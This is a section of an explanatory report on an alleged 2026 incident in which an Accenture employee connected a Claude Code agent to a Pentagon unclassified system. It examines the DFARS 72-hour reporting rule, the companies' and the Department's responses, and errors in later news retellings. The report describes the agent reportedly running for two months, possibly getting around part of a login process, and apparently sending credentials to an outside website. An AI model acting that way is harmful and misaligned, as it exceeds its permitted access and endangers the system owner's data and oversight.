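There is no public evidence that anyone misused the credentials or the map, and Cyberpresso, 凤凰网 and Antipov all say there is no sign of hackers in the classified systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because only the Department, Accenture and the unnamed site could check, and no account describes what any of them has checked.

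## Discovery, repair and the duty to report

According to WIRED, as Bot Mutiny relays it, the agent ran for two months "before it was identified and the vulnerability patched". Nobody has said publicly who found it, how or on what date.

### Who found the agent

The first people to learn of the agent were probably at Accenture or worked alongside its staff, for example a colleague who reviewed the employee's code. The sources told WIRED that Accenture's staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, and that the company did not at first report it to the government. If the Department's own monitoring had found the agent, the Department would have known without a report. This inference is weak, because one office in the Department might have noticed the agent without telling the office that manages the contract.

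The two months may have ended with the discovery or with the repair. If the discovery came on day 45 and the repair on day 60, the agent's login kept working for 15 days after somebody knew about it, which would reflect worse on the people who responded. If the discovery came on day 60 and the repair took another week, the access lasted 67 days, which would reflect worse on the monitoring.

The meaning of "patched" is also unclear. Patching normally means correcting faulty software, but the only software flaw in the accounts was on the outside website, and neither Accenture nor the Department could correct it. Perhaps the source meant that somebody cancelled the credentials or blocked the site.

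A thorough repair would also have required ending the agent's sessions, replacing every credential it could have read, and looking for accounts, keys and servers created during the two months. Somebody should have copied the disks and logs first, because cleaning up a system destroys evidence. No account describes which of these steps anyone took.

### Accenture's alleged handling

Constantin and 凤凰网 both repeat the claim that Accenture did not report the matter at first. "At first" suggests that the government found out later, but neither says whether Accenture or somebody else told it.

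The alleged lack of urgency might explain why the staff allegedly stayed silent. If they thought a colleague had merely used an unapproved tool, they may have treated it as a matter for the employee's manager. That would be less serious than deliberate concealment, but either way the Department would not have known that its passwords might have leaked. 凤凰网 notes that the sources' account conflicts with Accenture's.

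### The 72-hour rule

*252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the contract clause that sets defense contractors' security standard, also contains their main reporting duty. It requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's additions to the government's general purchasing rules.

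The definition of an incident is broad enough to apply without an attacker or proof of a leak. It covers actions over a computer network that result in a "compromise", or that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or its information. A compromise can be a disclosure to unauthorised people, or a breach of the system's security policy in which a disclosure, even an unintentional one, may have occurred.

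The reported events would almost certainly meet this definition. Even without the transfer to the outside website, two months of material going to Anthropic through a personal account would probably be enough. Matt Triner, the IT consultant WIRED interviewed, called the incident "absolutely one that would need to be reported".

However, the duty applies only if the incident affects a "covered contractor information system", the protected information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical, such as airlift or sealift. A coding job is unlikely to count as such support.

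When the duty applies, the contractor must:

1. Review its systems for evidence of compromise and identify the computers, servers, data and user accounts involved. The review must extend to other systems on its network that the incident may have exposed.
2. Report through DIBNet, the Department's website for defense contractors, within the 72 hours. This requires a digital certificate that the Department has approved.
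3. Preserve complete copies of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after submitting the report.
4. Give the Department access to further information or equipment if it wants to carry out a forensic analysis.

Contractors must also submit any malicious software they isolate. Claude Code would not normally count, because the definition covers software intended to do something unauthorised and harmful.

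The 90 days begin when the contractor submits the report, so a contractor that never reports is never allowed to delete the copies. But the copies can contain only what still exists when somebody makes them, and investigators could lose another day of Claude Code's 30-day session records with each day of delay.

### When the clock starts

In this invented example, the agent runs for 60 days before a colleague finds it, and the clause applies.

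| Date in 2026 | Event | The 72-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 09:00 | The employee connects the agent | Not running |
| Thursday 18 June, 14:20 | The agent sends credentials to an outside website | Not running |
| Friday 31 July, 16:00 | A colleague finds the agent and sees the transfer in a log | Starts |
| Saturday 1 August, 11:00 | An administrator removes the agent and replaces the passwords | Still running |
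| Monday 3 August, 16:00 | The company submits its report | Deadline |
| Sunday 1 November | The 90 days of preservation end | — |

The company reported on time, although the agent had been connected for nine weeks by then. The deadline does not depend on how long the agent ran, so the report would have been on time even after a year. The weekend counts because the clause sets the deadline in hours, not working days. Fixing the problem on Saturday does not remove the duty to report it.

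Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is reasonable, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. But the reporting rule doesn't make companies look for incidents. A contractor with poor monitoring may never discover one, and so never have to report it, which is why the separate rules on monitoring have to make contractors look.

The clause does not define "discovery". The employee knew about the connection from the first day. If the employee's knowledge counted as the company's, the report would have been due on 4 June. That reading seems strained, because the employee may not have known about the transfer or considered the connection an incident.

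A dispute over what happened after 31 July is more likely. Suppose the colleague tells a manager on 5 August, and the company's lawyers conclude on 12 August that the transfer was an incident. The company might argue that it discovered the incident on 12 August. That would be hard to defend, because the definition requires only a potentially adverse effect and the colleague had already seen the transfer. But a team that doesn't think the matter is serious can easily let three days pass before anyone who knows the clause hears of it.

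### The June 2026 document

Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED said Defense Department employees and federal contractors must report any cybersecurity incident within 72 hours. WIRED's source was a June 2026 Federal Register document on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules.

The description fits the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), which the government scheduled for publication on 23 June. The council consists of the White House's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies. The document is marked "Proposed rule", and the FAR Council (2026) also calls it a proposed rule in a companion request for comments on the paperwork involved, dated 25 June.

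The proposal was still pending on 7 October, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). It was therefore not binding while the agent was running. Procurement lawyers told Starks that the final rule could arrive by the end of 2026 and would probably come before the end of President Trump's term. The current FAR has no specific requirements for protecting CUI, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington.

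The 72-hour figure is correct for defense contractors, but it comes from the existing DFARS clause, which the proposal was written to match. The description Bot Mutiny relays is also too broad, because the clause does not cover every incident and applies to contractors, not to the Department's own employees, who report under internal rules.

An earlier draft, from January 2025, would have given contractors only eight hours to report an incident and made them report suspected incidents too. The June version extends the deadline to 72 hours and drops suspected incidents. It requires a report only when CUI has been disclosed without authorisation or improperly changed or destroyed, or when someone has gained unauthorised access to the system that holds it. The Defense clause is broader because even a possible disclosure can require a report.

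Some companies still want more time. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 calendar days, arguing that the shorter deadline would be difficult and costly to meet. Contractors also complain that agencies don't always mark CUI clearly, so a company may have to work out whether it has lost any before deciding whether to report.

A company rarely understands an incident within three days, so the proposal lets it send what it knows and complete the report later. Thirty days would be far too long when credentials have leaked, because the Department can't replace passwords it doesn't know have leaked.

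Another change in the proposal would matter more for a case like this, because it would require contractors to report within 72 hours if they discover that they have used a prohibited product on a contract. The prohibitions would include exclusions under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the law behind the remaining designation of Anthropic, if the government had listed them in the solicitation or on its contracting website. The duty would apply even if no data had leaked. But contractors would only have to check information they already had and would not have to conduct an audit, so they might not find an employee's private subscription.

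### Whether the rule covered this system

All the accounts place the agent on a Department system, so it is uncertain whether the existing 72-hour rule applied. A covered system must be unclassified and "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor". The Department amended the definition in October 2016 to clarify this, according to the Federal Register notice (2016). The system must also handle covered defense information, which roughly means CUI connected with the contractor's work for the Department. *Subpart 204.73*, the part of DFARS that governs the use of the clause, likewise covers only information on contractors' systems.

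Several arrangements would fit the published facts.

| Arrangement | Whether the 72-hour rule applies |
|---|---|
| The Department runs the system and Accenture's staff only use it | Probably not to the system itself |
| Accenture runs the system for the Department | Yes, if it handles covered defense information |
| The agent ran on an Accenture laptop that handled such information | Yes, because of the laptop |
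| The agent ran on a virtual desktop, and the laptop only displayed the screen | Depends mainly on who runs the virtual desktop |

The rule can apply to a system that the Department owns, because the clause expressly includes contractor systems that are part of an IT service operated for the government. The employee's administrative access does not show that Accenture ran this system, since a person can administer servers on a platform that the Department or another company is responsible for running.

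If Claude Code was running on an Accenture laptop, it would have brought material from the Department's system onto the laptop and sent it to Anthropic. Even a laptop that only transmits covered defense information is a covered system, so the incident would have affected a contractor's system as well as the Department's. With a virtual desktop, the files and programs stay on a remote server, and the laptop exchanges only keystrokes, mouse movements and images with it. The June proposal explicitly excludes laptops used this way. The current clause has no exception for them, but it would be hard to argue that the incident affected a laptop that never held the files.

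商傳媒, which cites the DFARS rule in its retelling, concludes that it isn't publicly known whether the clause applied or whether Accenture broke it. That is right, because the public record doesn't establish who ran the system, which machine the agent was on or what the contract required.

### Other duties to report

If the 72-hour rule did not apply, Accenture and its staff would probably still have had to tell the Department. The DFARS clause expressly leaves a contractor's other reporting duties in place, and there are several candidates:

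- The Department's main cybersecurity instruction, DoDI 8500.01, tells authorised users to report security events immediately to the officer responsible for the system's security. This would apply to the employee and to any colleague with an account who learned what had happened.
- Contracts for work on government systems often set their own reporting deadlines, some of them shorter than 72 hours.
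- A company that provides a cloud service to the Department must report incidents related to that service under a separate DFARS clause, 252.239-7010. This would matter if Accenture ran the platform.
- If the employee had a security clearance, the rules for companies that handle classified information might have required Accenture to report the conduct as a possible sign of unreliability.

The first of these duties is the hardest to avoid, because it applies to anyone with an account, whoever owns the system. It requires telling one officer, who might have learned of the agent without a formal report from Accenture.

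Once the Department knows of an incident that it considers "major", the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 gives it seven days to inform Congress. The Department has not said publicly whether it considered this a major incident, or an incident at all.

### Why a contractor might not report

Triner told WIRED that the government wants contractors to work faster and at lower cost, but that a company may lose contracts if it admits a security incident. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the Defense Department.

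The Department's rules are meant to make reporting safer. Under *Subpart 204.73*, an incident that a contractor reports is not by itself evidence of inadequate security. The contracting officer must consult the Department's cybersecurity staff before assessing whether the company complied. But the officer must consider the incident as part of an overall assessment, so a report can still lead to awkward questions. The rule doesn't oblige the Department to extend a contract or award the next one.

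The June 2026 proposal goes further in the same direction. After receiving comments, the FAR Council removed the January 2025 draft's wording on contractors' liability. Under that draft, a contractor "at fault for a CUI incident" would have faced financial consequences, according to *FAR Council Unveils Long Anticipated Rule for Controlled Unclassified Information*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

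The DFARS clause sets no fine for a late report. Bureauify's *Cybersecurity Compliance*, a commercial guide for contractors, warns that a contractor that misses the deadline can have its contract terminated and be held liable under the False Claims Act. That law punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, with damages of up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. According to Starks, the government has increasingly used the law against contractors with poor cybersecurity since 2022.

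To prove that a late report was fraud, the government would have to show that the company knew it was breaking its obligations, or deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out, and that the breach mattered to the decision to pay. That would make it difficult to prosecute staff who honestly misjudged an incident, and much easier to prosecute a manager who told them to keep quiet.

A simple calculation shows how the incentives work. Suppose a contract brings in $20 million of profit, and reporting an incident carries a 10 percent risk of losing it. The expected cost of reporting is then $2 million. If the company stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it loses the contract and pays another $10 million, for a total of $30 million. Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below

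2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.067, or about 7 percent.

Doubling the payment to $20 million lowers this threshold to 5 percent. Halving the risk of losing the contract after an honest report lowers it to about 3 percent. With these invented numbers, protecting companies that report lowers the threshold more than punishing those that don't. The False Claims Act also helps by making exposure more likely, because it lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

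The calculation treats the company as one decision-maker, but the people who first learn of an incident have their own jobs to consider. In early October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor for failing to patch a flaw that had exposed details of thousands of FBI employees, according to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's reporting. Nobody has established a connection with the Pentagon case. Still, a team leader deciding whether to pass on bad news might worry more about being removed than about the company's liability.

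There is no public evidence that Accenture's staff made such a calculation. The sources claim the staff didn't think the matter was serious, which suggests they simply didn't recognise it as an incident they had to report.

### Accenture's claim that it complied

Accenture told WIRED that it "fully complied" with its "legal and contractual obligations". According to Bot Mutiny, when WIRED pressed Accenture, the company did not dispute that something had happened that could be called an incident.

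This could be true even if the sources are right that Accenture did not report at first. If the Department ran the system and the agent never affected an Accenture machine with protected information on it, the 72-hour rule may not have applied. Accenture may also have reported later and consider that report timely, counting from when it decided there had been an incident. The first argument would be stronger, because the clause does not let a contractor wait until it is certain. But neither would explain why nobody promptly told the system's security officer, if that is what happened.

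If Accenture reported through DIBNet, the Department should be able to find the report, because DIBNet automatically assigns a number to each one. The public may never see it, because the clause requires the government to protect information in such reports that identifies the contractor.

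## Publication in October 2026 and the responses

WIRED published Vittoria Elliott's article on Thursday 29 October 2026, as Constantin notes. Nearly everything the public knows about the agent comes from the article, so readers have to judge the case largely by the quality of Elliott's sources.

### WIRED's sources

WIRED relied on unnamed people for its account of what happened on the network. Bot Mutiny quotes one of them, whom WIRED described as aware of the incident but not authorised to speak to the press. That person could work for Accenture, the Department or another company working on the same system, and may have read the logs or only heard about the incident from a colleague.

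The source told WIRED that the incident "puts all the data that's in there at risk". This would be literally true only if the employee's account could read all the data on the system, which nobody has confirmed. The claim that Accenture did not report the matter at first has slightly better support, because WIRED attributed it to more than one source, but those sources may have learned it from the same place, such as a team meeting.

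Bot Mutiny and 凤凰网 give the fullest retellings, and neither mentions a log, an e-mail or an incident report that WIRED had seen. WIRED may have seen such documents and not disclosed them to protect its sources. It used public records for background, including the NIST listing and the government's spending database, but these can't show that the incident took place.

The article also quotes two experts, Jake Williams and Matt Triner, on what an incident like this could lead to and why contractors might not report one. There is no sign that either had first-hand knowledge of the case, so their comments don't confirm it.

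WIRED did not name the outside website, which seems reasonable because the site may still hold the passwords. Without the name, though, other journalists can't look up the NIST entry to see when it appeared or whether somebody had fixed the flaw by then. The retellings don't name the employee, the system or the contract either, and it is unclear whether WIRED knew these details.

### Accenture's response

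Accenture's spokesperson told WIRED that the company takes all concerns seriously, that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that Accenture met its obligations.

Accenture's phrase "without merit" is weaker than a statement that the events did not happen. Accenture could have said that no employee had connected an AI agent to the system, or that no passwords had left it. The phrase would also fit a case in which an employee did connect the agent but the investigators found no proof of a leak and no breach of contract. In that case, WIRED's main claim and Accenture's statement could both be true.

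WIRED pressed Accenture further, and according to Bot Mutiny, the company did not dispute that there had been something that could be characterised as an incident. This makes it harder to read the company's statement as a denial that anything happened. It isn't an admission, though, because a spokesperson may refuse to argue over a journalist's choice of words.

Accenture has not said who carried out the investigation. It could have been a law firm that Accenture hired, a separate team inside the company or the Department itself, and these would differ greatly in independence. The investigators would have needed the Department's logs, or at least the employee's machine, to rule out the transfer, and nobody has said whether they had either.

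The timing of the investigation is also unknown. A thorough investigation normally takes weeks, so this one probably began before WIRED asked for comment. If so, somebody had already raised the allegations, either inside Accenture or with its customer.

### The Department's response

The Defense Department's spokesperson said only that the Department "does not comment" on the state of its networks. There is a good reason for this policy, because if the Department denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, its silence would confirm them. Its refusal to comment is therefore not evidence for or against the report.

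However, the Department could say whether Accenture reported an incident under the 72-hour rule, or whether the employee still has an account, without describing any system or the status of a network. It has published no answer to either question.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic directed WIRED to its usage policy. Bot Mutiny quotes two rules from the policy, one against bypassing security controls without authorisation and one against interfering with "the operation of military bases and related infrastructure". The rule about military bases fits the case poorly, since the employee was apparently trying to get work done for the military. If the agent did get around part of the login process, the rule about security controls fits better.

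Anthropic cited the policy but neither denied the report nor confirmed that one of its customers had broken the rules. It has not said whether it identified the account, closed it or told the Department about it. It may not know which account was involved, because the published reports don't name the employee.

If Anthropic could identify the account, its records might help settle some of the dispute. They could show when the agent was active and perhaps some of what it read, depending on the account's settings and how long Anthropic keeps the records. They would be less useful for tracing the transfer to the outside website, because a command on the employee's machine could have sent the data there directly.

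### What the later coverage added

Bot Mutiny, 凤凰网, 商傳媒 and TechRadar all published versions of the story on 30 October. Antipov published the latest known retelling on 2 November. None of these accounts includes its own source for the incident, and no independent confirmation had emerged by early December.

Some versions are several steps from the original. InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026) is a Ukrainian article based on a report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which was based on WIRED's. Details and qualifications are easily lost in retelling, and even a single step can remove them, as in the headline of Collins's TechRadar article, *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (2026).

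| Retelling | What it claims | What the fuller accounts support |
|---|---|---|
| Collins, headline | The contractor connected the agent "and then sent data to a high-risk website" | The agent, not the person, "appears" to have sent the data |
| InternetUA | The agent sent out passwords and a "detailed" map | WIRED's "appears" applies here too, and nobody has described the map |
| 凤凰网, headline | A banned AI ran on the network for two months | Department staff could not use Claude in October, but it isn't known whether a ban existed when the employee connected the agent |
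| Constantin, subheading | "A breach that was not reported" | Accenture allegedly did not report it at first |

Constantin restores the words "at first" in the body text, and 凤凰网 says in its article only that Claude is currently barred. People who read only the headlines would miss both corrections. The ban grew out of Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in March. In *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called that designation unprecedented.

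The quotation at the start of Collins's headline came from the anonymous source. InternetUA attributes a similar warning about a huge threat to "experts", which makes the warning sound more authoritative. Readers can also easily confuse the source's "100 percent" with Williams's, which answered a different question, whether altered code could reach a classified network.

The most serious error is in 商傳媒's article of 30 October, which says the agent could reach SIPRNet. Its headline says an AI agent had permission to enter the Pentagon's classified network. The fuller accounts place the agent only on NIPRNet.

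The same article states that a US defence contractor let its own AI agent into the system. In English, a "contractor" can be a company or a person who works for one, and 商傳媒 seems to have chosen the wrong meaning, which turns one employee's private shortcut into company policy. The article doesn't name Accenture or mention its denial, so readers can't tell from it that anyone disputes the story.

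商傳媒 also says the Department believes that any information about NIPRNet that isn't already public should count as classified. No other retelling mentions this view, and it is hard to reconcile with the existence of controlled unclassified information, which is neither public nor classified.

The article is more useful where it reports Williams's view that stealing data from the classified networks would be relatively difficult, even with malicious code inside them. Williams considered a denial-of-service attack more likely, in which the code floods a system with requests until it slows down or stops. Such an attack would slow intelligence work, and staff might stop trusting their tools. Williams's assessment is consistent with the difficulty of getting files out of an isolated network, though the article's mistakes elsewhere are a reason for some caution.

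### The FBI case

WIRED also mentioned another case involving Accenture. Two sources told Reuters that the FBI removed an Accenture contractor on 5 October 2026 (Winter and Satter, 2026, *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*). The removal followed a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of FBI employees, including descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, street addresses of people working in human intelligence, and medical and psychiatric records.

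The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, confirmed on the record that a contractor had failed to install a security patch on a platform that an outside organisation managed. The FBI did not identify the platform or the organisation. Reuters' two sources said the platform was PeopleSoft, human resources software from Oracle, and the organisation was Accenture. The hacking group ShinyHunters said it had used PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site in September.

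Google had warned in June of an extortion campaign against organisations using PeopleSoft, and Oracle offered fixes for a weakness in the software the same day. If the contractor missed one of those fixes, the site was open to attack for about three months. Reuters could not establish whether the people responsible for the site had installed the fixes as advised.

Bot Mutiny also exaggerates slightly here by reporting that the FBI found an Accenture contractor at fault. The FBI confirmed the fault but not the company. DiMolfetta (2026) also names Accenture in the headline, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, but is more cautious than Reuters about the damage, writing that the intrusion "may have exposed" employees' information.

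Accenture told Reuters it was "proud to support the mission of the FBI" and did not answer questions about the contractor or the patch. Its reply about the Pentagon was much firmer. The difference may be a small sign that Accenture had an investigation to rely on, or it may only reflect that the FBI had already confirmed its case and the Department had not.

No one has established a link between the two cases. Outside hackers used a known flaw that somebody had left open in the FBI case. The Pentagon case allegedly involves an employee who brought in an unapproved tool, and there is no evidence of hackers. Two incidents are also too few to show that a company with so many government projects has unusually poor security. Showing that would require a comparison with other large contractors.

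### Accenture's federal contracts

WIRED took its contract figures from USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million (about 17 percent) with the Defense Department.

Some individual awards look too large to fit into this total. DefenseScoop's *Post-Advana rebrand, Accenture selected for $821M War Data Platform integration deal* describes a five-year order worth up to $821 million for work on the Department's main data and analytics platform. Edwards (2026) reported in *Accenture Federal Services Wins $480M Army JETMS Contract* that Accenture's federal subsidiary also won an Army contract in September 2026, worth up to $480.4 million, to develop task management software that uses AI. Together they are worth up to about $1.3 billion, more than twice WIRED's figure for the whole Department.

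The likely explanation is that these two amounts are ceilings, the most the government can spend if it orders everything a contract allows. The database also records how much money the government has committed, which is usually far less than the ceiling in a contract's early years. It is unclear from the retellings which measure WIRED used or what period it covered. Another possibility is that the database lists some of the Department's orders under the General Services Administration.

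There is no public evidence that either award concerns the system in WIRED's report.

### Official action since publication

By early December 2026, no letter from Congress, inspector general review, contract decision or new Pentagon instruction about the case had become public. Legal action or an investigation could be under way without the public knowing. A private lawsuit under the False Claims Act stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to join it, and courts often extend that period. Inspectors general don't announce every investigation.

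Officials have sometimes reacted faster to similar reports. After ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China, Hegseth announced an audit and an investigation the next month. But a former Microsoft vice president had spoken to ProPublica on the record about the arrangement. In the Accenture case, nobody with direct knowledge has spoken publicly, so the Department can avoid the subject more easily.

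The Department did take some related steps in November. Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that DISA had begun looking for a company to build a prototype for managing identities and access across the Department. The prototype is meant to support a shift to zero trust, in which a system keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network. A week later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* on plans to make AI a basic part of training for cybersecurity staff. Both steps could help with cases like this one, but nothing published connects either step to this case.

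Two other steps came too early to be responses to the article. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Davies, the Department's chief information officer, signed guidance on software development with AI on 31 August, and that it took effect on 8 September. By then the employee must already have connected the agent. No one has suggested that officials knew of the incident when they wrote the guidance, though it is conceivable.

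On 8 October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill that would make the Department set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill is about commercial AI models that the Department already uses. An employee's private account is a different problem, because the Department would first have to discover it.
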